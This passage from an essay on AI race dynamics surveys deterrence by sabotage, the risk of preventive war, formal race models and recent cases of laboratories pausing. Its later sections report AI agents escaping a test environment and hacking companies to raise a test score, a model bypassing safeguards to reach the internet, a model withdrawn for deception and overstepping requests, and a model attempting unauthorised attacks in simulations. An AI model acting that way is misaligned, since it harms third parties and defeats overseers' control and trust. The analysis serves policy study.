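The effect of sabotage is also uncertain. If someone interferes with a model's training, its developers can return to a saved copy. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises that simulate an AI race, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue more slowly.

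Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats are useful even against a state that refuses to stop, because it must spend time and money protecting itself. MAIM would then slow the state down rather than deter it. This could still preserve a balance between close rivals, since a leader three months ahead would lose its lead if sabotage delayed it by four months.

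Wildeford doubts in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that victims could identify the attacker or that retaliation would be reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that neither problem matters, because the threat is to disrupt an AI project, not to punish an attack. Their reply answers the objection about deterrence, but anonymous sabotage could still lead a government to blame the wrong country.

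*Against racing to AGI* warns that if laboratories became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile threats alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory needs much of the same protection to keep out thieves and other criminals.

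*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States harder to defeat, whoever leads in AI. It recommends a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without racing or slowing progress. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this would shorten defence time without changing the lag. It would also give a country less reason to attack first, because falling behind would be less dangerous.

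### How a race can provoke a war

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that racing defeats its own purpose. If China and Russia expect an American victory to leave them defenceless, they have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

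The United States could avoid rivals using force against its project in three ways, but none is promising. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing. It might keep the project secret, although huge data centres are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying may let rivals keep up, but preventing it would give them more reason to use force.

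Katzke and Futerman therefore see a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will, so verification would not need to be perfect.

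The conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident in its rival's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, each side would want to race even if certain that the other would not. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because they think a state that won would still risk war, losing control of its AI, and a domestic concentration of power that could end democracy. Someone who considers those risks small would assign a higher value.

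The two also think that gradual progress is unlikely to give anyone a decisive advantage, because rivals would see it coming and could intervene or copy the technology. A slow takeoff would weaken the case for racing, but it would also give a worried rival more time to attack. Mateusz, who wrote for the same research group as Katzke, suggests that if no decisive advantage is attainable, the two countries might race anyway and end up in a more heavily armed version of the Cold War, with neither daring to strike first.

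### Promises that a rising power cannot keep

A leader could try to calm its rivals by promising not to use its future power against them, but it may have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. This is a *commitment problem*, one of the main explanations Fearon gave in 1995 for why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. The political scientist Robert Powell later showed how rapid shifts in power can cause such wars.

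Suppose that a follower has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have only a 10 per cent chance next year. Whoever wins, each side would suffer losses worth 15 per cent of whatever is at stake. By fighting now, the follower can expect 50 − 15 = 35 per cent. Next year the leader could expect 90 − 15 = 75 per cent from a war, so it would concede at most 25 per cent, less than the follower can expect from fighting now. Both would prefer an equal split to war, but the follower cannot trust the leader to honour that split next year.

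In this example the follower attacks because the 40-point shift is greater than the two sides' combined losses from war, which are 30 points. If the same shift took four years, at 10 points a year, neither side would gain from fighting in any year, provided they could renegotiate each time. A slow takeoff therefore reduces the pressure to attack early, unless much of the shift comes suddenly near the end.

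Burdette and Demelash reach a similar conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They find preventive attack most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, the shift between nuclear states should be much smaller than 40 points. But the decision to attack depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

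Fearon's other main explanation for war was that states hide their strength and have reasons to lie about it. AI could make this worse, because even a developer has trouble measuring what its own model can do. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems are especially likely in a conflict between AI systems and people.

### Which arguments apply to companies?

Companies have no armies and are subject to governments with police and courts. A laboratory that hacked a rival would risk prosecution whether or not the attack succeeded, which makes attacking less attractive. The rival could also rely on the state for protection, however far behind its own AI was. The Lag-Attack-Defense model would therefore fit companies well only if the leader's AI could overpower the government too, or if the government sided with the leader.

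In a lawful version of the model, a company stops renting computing power to a rival. SpaceX's first contract to rent computing power to Anthropic let either side leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic needed longer than that to find other chips, it would lose part of its computing power in the meantime. This would hurt Anthropic but probably not disable it, because it has other suppliers.

MAIM is a theory about states, but companies would be the targets. A foreign government would probably aim first at the project that frightened it most, which could narrow the gap between the leading laboratory and the rest. But laboratories often rent chips from the same cloud companies, so an attack on one data center could stop several of them, including cautious ones.

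The commitment problem is usually milder between companies than between states, because courts can enforce contracts between companies. A laboratory that expects to fall behind can also merge with another, hire the leader's staff or lobby for regulation. The problem is harder between a laboratory and its own government. The laboratory can promise to obey the law, but it cannot prove that it will still do so if its AI becomes more powerful than the state. As Katzke and Futerman note, whoever controlled such a system would have a decisive advantage at home as well as abroad. A government that takes this possibility seriously has reason to seize the laboratory while doing so is still easy.

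## Do models of AI races predict that cautious laboratories lose?

Competition could weaken cautious laboratories even if no one attacks them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage to those that put speed first. In formal models of AI races, however, cautious laboratories rarely go out of business, but competition often makes them less cautious. The pressure to be less cautious is strongest when finishing first is worth far more than anything a laboratory earns along the way.

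### A race for one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions always slow a team down. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

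Suppose a team with capability 1.0 chooses safety 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.6. A weaker rival with capability 0.8 and safety 0.1 scores 0.7 and wins, although its AI has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The rival may be no better off for winning. Its victory has an expected value of only 0.1, whereas letting the more careful team win would have been worth 0.4 × (1 − enmity) to it, which is 0.2 at enmity 0.5 and 0 at enmity 1.

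If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one can respond by lowering its own safety until the rival no longer gains by undercutting it. That safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity, so here it is 0.4 at enmity 0.5 and 0.2 at enmity 1. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the stronger team wins, but doubling enmity halves its safety. The most capable team also wins if each team knows only its own capability. It is then usually the most careful team too, because weaker teams take bigger risks to compensate.

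If the teams do not even know their own capabilities, they all choose the same level:

Safety = μ / (enmity × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

Here μ is the top of the range from which each team's capability is drawn at random. The formula balances two effects. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. With μ set to 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

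| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

Reducing enmity between teams either lowers the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk too, but more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. For example, when μ, the relative importance of capability, is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and about 0.5 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

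Whether ignorance makes a race safer depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Overall, races in their model are safer when all rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and his colleagues assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins. Such a race would be especially dangerous for today's leading laboratories, which know they are close together.

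### Short races and long ones

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of 100 developers who race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely but then repeat their opponent's last move. Each round brings some income, and the first to finish also gets a large prize. Developing safely costs something every round. Developing unsafely is faster but risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Here too, a strategy dies out because developers switch to another, not because they go bankrupt.

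In a short race, the prize outweighs the income from the rounds. Let s be the speed of unsafe developers relative to safe ones, and p the probability of a setback for a developer who is always unsafe. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe ones also share it, and they get it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off if all are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

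But an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Safe development spreads through the population only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between the two thresholds, everyone would prefer a safe race, but unsafe developers take over. With more than two developers in each race, the range in which safety prevails by itself disappears, because one unsafe competitor is enough to beat all the safe ones.

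In a long race, regular income matters more than the prize, and safe developers usually prevail. They can prevail even when taking some extra risk would make everyone better off.

A race counts as "long" in this model when the prize for finishing first, divided by the number of years the race lasts, is small compared with the laboratories' annual income during the race. Suppose a takeoff lasts four years, laboratories earn $100 billion a year, and finishing first is worth $10 trillion. The prize then amounts to $2.5 trillion per year of racing, which is 25 times the annual income. The race would have to last a century for the two amounts to be equal. A slow takeoff can therefore still be a short race, with strong pressure against caution. If finishing first were worth only $200 billion, the same four years would be closer to a long race.

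Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 172 pairs of people play a similar game. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often players made unsafe moves. Players had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe move after their opponent made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, and winners had generally taken more than losers. The analyses of opponents' moves and race position were exploratory, and the effect of position was statistically weak. Still, they suggest that a careful laboratory may respond more to a rival's unsafe choices than to the size of the risk.

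### When better safety invites more risk

In the models so far, a developer gains nothing by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race in which waiting can help. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker but safer one, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk and is then very likely to win. A cautious state can therefore win by learning faster, provided its rival does not first deploy a risky version and succeed.

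In the model, safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the follower can wait, and above 20 per cent the leader can too. If research cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent, each attempt would be safer, but the race would be more likely to end in disaster because both states would stop waiting. Once the technology is safe enough that both would deploy it anyway, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

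The danger also depends on how hostile the follower is and how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile or much weaker follower holds back until it catches up. A very hostile follower that is only somewhat behind may deploy technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. The leader may then hurry too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, so the danger falls. Helping a follower catch up can therefore make a hostile race safer but a milder one more dangerous.

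### Laboratories that divide their compute

Two models from 2026 treat safety as a question of how laboratories divide limited resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split a fixed stock of resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they race even though they expect the result to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). The fear of being pre-empted has a similar effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

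When there are fewer laboratories than the critical number, giving each one more compute makes the outcome safer, because they spend enough of the increase on safety, but when there are more, extra compute adds to the danger. Restricting compute could therefore increase the danger in a market with only a few laboratories.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the takeoff itself. Each laboratory divides a growing stock of compute between customers, safety and research into more capable AI. Safety always gets 5 per cent. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. The results are:

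| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11 per cent | 28 months | 53 per cent |
| Three race | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Four race | 95 per cent | 15 months | 81 per cent |
| Three compete, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| Three follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

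The 18-month and 75 per cent figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons are more informative than the individual numbers.

Caution hurts a laboratory less here than in Armstrong's model. If one of three laboratories halves its capability research while its rivals keep to their 18-month schedule, it arrives only about four months after them, because its compute keeps growing. Its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 27 per cent. Arriving a year late would cut that chance to 17 per cent. Half of the industry's final value does not depend on who wins the prize, so even a late laboratory keeps a business.

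But one laboratory's restraint does much less for everyone's safety than a common rule. Its rivals only partly match its slowdown, and if the prize is small compared with the rest of the business, a modest slowdown by one laboratory can make the others speed up. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, the others slow down in response.

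Regulation that covers only safety spending also has a limited effect. Gan considered a rule that made all three laboratories raise the share of compute they devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 per cent, but the laboratories offset part of the safety gain by putting all their remaining compute into capability research.

### If the winner does not take everything

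Competition for the prize explains much of the racing in these models. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent when speed no longer affects who gets the prize. But Gan set the strength of this incentive so that the laboratories would put half their compute into research, which partly builds in the result. Each laboratory also bears only a third of the danger it creates. If each took all of that danger into account but still competed for the prize, the probability would fall to 33 per cent. The laboratories therefore race this fast only when they both compete for the prize and ignore the danger they create for others.

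In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) replace the single prize with continuing profits. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and each can respond to the other. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm's AI exceeds a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. "Pacing" means keeping level with that threshold.

Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ a measure of the disaster risk from racing. Looking only at strategies that depend on the current position, the results are:

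- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both permanent racing and pacing are stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the risk is a constant 0.3 whenever AI is ahead of the threshold. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If safety advances at nine-tenths of that speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes the stable outcome. Faster safety research supports caution here, whereas it can encourage risk in the model by Stafford and his colleagues. This is partly because Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold keeps rising, so a firm that paces itself can still develop and earn more.

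In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races again, earns only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed. That loss is still enough to keep a firm that cares only about profit from slowing down. If firms also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

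In repeated play, where firms can respond to one another, hidden progress also makes cheating more attractive, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At some levels of risk, pacing works only if the delay between developing a model and deploying it is short enough. Anthropic's delay of at least 47 days with Claude Mythos 5.2 could therefore matter even if the company did not intend to hide anything. Armstrong's teams cannot punish a cheat, so knowing more about one another does not help them deter cheating.

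Rivals could also share the prize. Under a "windfall clause", a developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong's model to study such promises. In a two-team race where each team knows both teams' capabilities, a promise that cut enmity from 1 to 0.5 would lower the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also lets the winner's advantage vary, and argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments are weaker if the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the losers would then depend on its goodwill for their share.

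### If safety costs little speed

A cautious developer falls less far behind when cutting corners gains its rivals little. In Armstrong's model, a larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Doubling μ from 1 to 2 reduces the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to zero for two teams with enmity 1 that know neither their own capability nor each other's.

Being slower hurts safe developers more in the model by Han and his colleagues, because any speed advantage wins the whole prize in a short race. Cutting the unsafe developers' advantage from 50 to 10 per cent lowers the risk of a setback needed for safety to prevail only from 78 to 70 per cent. If the advantage vanished, safe and unsafe developers would finish together and share the prize, and safety would prevail at any risk of a setback. The all-or-nothing prize therefore harms safe developers more than the size of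 the delay does.

Some safety work makes AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, began partly as safety research and later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. If safety added to a team's score in Armstrong's model, every team would choose as much of it as possible. Delaying a release for testing, or refusing to build a dangerous capability, fits much better with the model's original assumption that safety lowers the score. A laboratory could therefore look careful by doing safety work that helps its products and still neglect precautions that only slow it down.

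### If customers pay for reliability

Han and his colleagues included a simple form of customer pressure. In each round, users have some chance of discovering a developer's unsafe practices and refusing its product. In their main examples, a round's income is 4, safety costs 1, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. In a very long race with no chance of discovery, developers who are always safe prevail over those who are always unsafe only if the unsafe developers' risk of a setback is above 64 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance of discovery, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance, safe developers prevail even if that risk is zero.

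In a short race, the chance of discovery makes almost no difference, because a developer can afford to lose a few rounds of income if it still wins the prize. Customers can therefore protect cautious laboratories only if their business is worth enough relative to the prize.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market of this kind, in which one AI developer supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its model in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Safety training makes such errors less common without making the model less useful. Competition then leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, the opposite of what happens in a race for one prize.

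The developer may still spend too little, because it pays for the safety training while the agencies keep part of the benefit. A minimum safety requirement would raise investment, although a very strict one could make the developer leave the market. Frontier laboratories are in the developer's position when they sell their models to other businesses. The economic model covers only everyday errors, which customers can notice and avoid. A travel agency can't tell in the same way whether its supplier's next AI model might escape human control, so demand for reliable chatbots gives a laboratory little reason to guard against that.

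## What has happened to laboratories that held back?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each slowed down alone several times, at least briefly, and neither has lost its place at the frontier. Yet in the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development. They said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

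| What the laboratory held back | For how long | Public rank before | Public rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: the first Claude, 2022 | About six months | No public model | First in March 2024 |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nine weeks | Three points behind OpenAI | First in June, by nearly five points |
| OpenAI: training of its newest models, summer 2026 | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run | Behind Anthropic | Tied for first in September, on revised tests |
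| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled, with a successor about seven weeks later | Tied for first | Second in November, three points behind |
| Anthropic: training of its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | First | Not yet known |

The ranks for 2026 are from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

### The first Claude and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's longest delay was with its first model, the original Claude. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei said that the company put off the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude did not go on sale until March 2023. Anthropic probably lost a large part of the consumer market because of the delay, but a year later it had the best public model, and it eventually overtook OpenAI in revenue, mostly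 by selling to businesses. This is the only case in the table where the laboratory had no established product to support it while it waited.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software. Other customers did not get a model of the same class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

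The wait seems to have cost Anthropic little revenue, since its run rate rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, which include the nine weeks. A laboratory that restricts sales of a model can still use it in its own research, so the wait did not necessarily slow Anthropic's progress.

The results for the rest of the summer are harder to interpret, because the US government imposed delays of its own. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Since the government held back both leaders, neither had much chance to benefit from the other's delay.

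### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled model

OpenAI's delays began with an accident. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

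OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety policy required.

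OpenAI wrote that these precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitored.

Customers do not seem to have minded the delay. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about a month after the August announcement. By 11 September, people were using it so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A shortage of compute was limiting sales, and the extra monitoring can only have made the shortage worse.

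OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September, the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive. It also went beyond what people had asked for without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

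OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its developer conference, which was awkward timing. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, but the revenue figures don't show that many did. OpenAI's run rate rose by about three-quarters between the end of July and late November, while Anthropic's rose by only a quarter. But OpenAI might have grown faster with GPT-6.1 Astra on sale, and much of its growth may have come from GPT-6 Astra before the cancellation.

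OpenAI also gave up less than the cancellation suggests. It said that it would build later versions on the same base model, so it kept the result of the first stage of training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, between two and six weeks after the cancelled model was due. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that the model attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

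The pauses of July and September are weak evidence about what happens to cautious laboratories, because both followed security failures. Even an incautious company has legal and practical reasons to stop when its software has just broken into other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on test results before any public release.

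### Moonshot's filtered training data

Moonshot weakened one of its model's skills rather than delaying its release. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over that model.

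Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models in early December, but Moonshot's restraint was mild. Most customers don't choose a model for its ability to attack computers, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot removed.

### Anthropic's six-week training delay

Anthropic's most recent delay is the most deliberate, as no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what people intend.

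Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This pause could cost it more revenue than the training delay, because it affects models that are nearly ready to sell.

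ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's public lead over OpenAI was only about a week, so it could easily lose first place by releasing a model six weeks late. But any such loss would not appear until the model would otherwise have gone on sale, probably some months into 2027.

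The AI Futures Project expects a much smaller effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. The estimate, which comes from the group's AI takeoff model, assumes that the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues, so the company can presumably keep testing new methods and improving its existing models. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

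The forecasters attach more importance to another of Anthropic's measures. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei suggested that governments require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's median estimates are:

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
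|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are very uncertain. They assume the wait applies throughout the takeoff, and the second row generously assumes it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A wait has more effect than starting one training run late because it slows each round of improvement.

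Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using their current best model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse than the new one.

If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the slowdown from the training delay does little for safety, though the delay could still be valuable if Anthropic uses the time to protect the model's weights. The delay would also barely weaken Anthropic's technical position, so surviving it would not show that a laboratory could survive a delay that set it back much further.

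Anthropic was also progressing very fast before it slowed down. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, Anthropic would advance as far in twelve weeks as it did in twelve weeks of 2025, even if it made no progress for six of them.

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 per cent on the day, less than two weeks after a stock market listing that had raised a record $81 billion. But some buyers may have cared more about rumours, spread over the preceding weekend, that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. In September, Jackson had seen signs of investors responding badly to talk of unsafe models. One day's share price is therefore weak evidence about whether markets reward caution.

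Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay sets a laboratory back. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time and compute on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

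### Does a reputation for caution pay?

Amodei argues that caution can be a competitive advantage. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a laboratory adopts a responsible practice and gains staff or customers because of it, which gives its rivals a reason to copy the practice. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

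If this is common, a cautious laboratory gains something in return for the time it loses. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's recruiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have reason to praise its practices, so their praise could mislead other companies about how much those practices matter.

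Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about how much Anthropic has given up. Amodei writes that it has sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice. Amodei also concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic has to keep racing to keep its influence over safety.

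Some of the people most likely to value caution no longer consider Anthropic cautious. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and days later, when the company listed on the stock market, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. If these critics are right, Anthropic is only more careful than its competitors, or better at describing its care, and its success is not that of a cautious laboratory.

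Jackson rejects the simplest version of this suspicion, that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to attract attention, because many people in the industry sincerely believe that the technology is dangerous. A more serious difficulty is that the recent cases come mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the best models, the most customers and the largest contracts for compute. Jackson expects the laboratories that are behind (he lists Google, SpaceX's xAI and Meta) to have the strongest incentives to ignore safety concerns. The leaders can withstand a delay of a few weeks, but a laboratory three months behind and short of money might not recover from it.

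### Safety policies that mention rivals

A laboratory can also become less cautious without any visible defeat, by relaxing its own rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models with "High" capability "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For the more dangerous "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI applied this rule to Astra.

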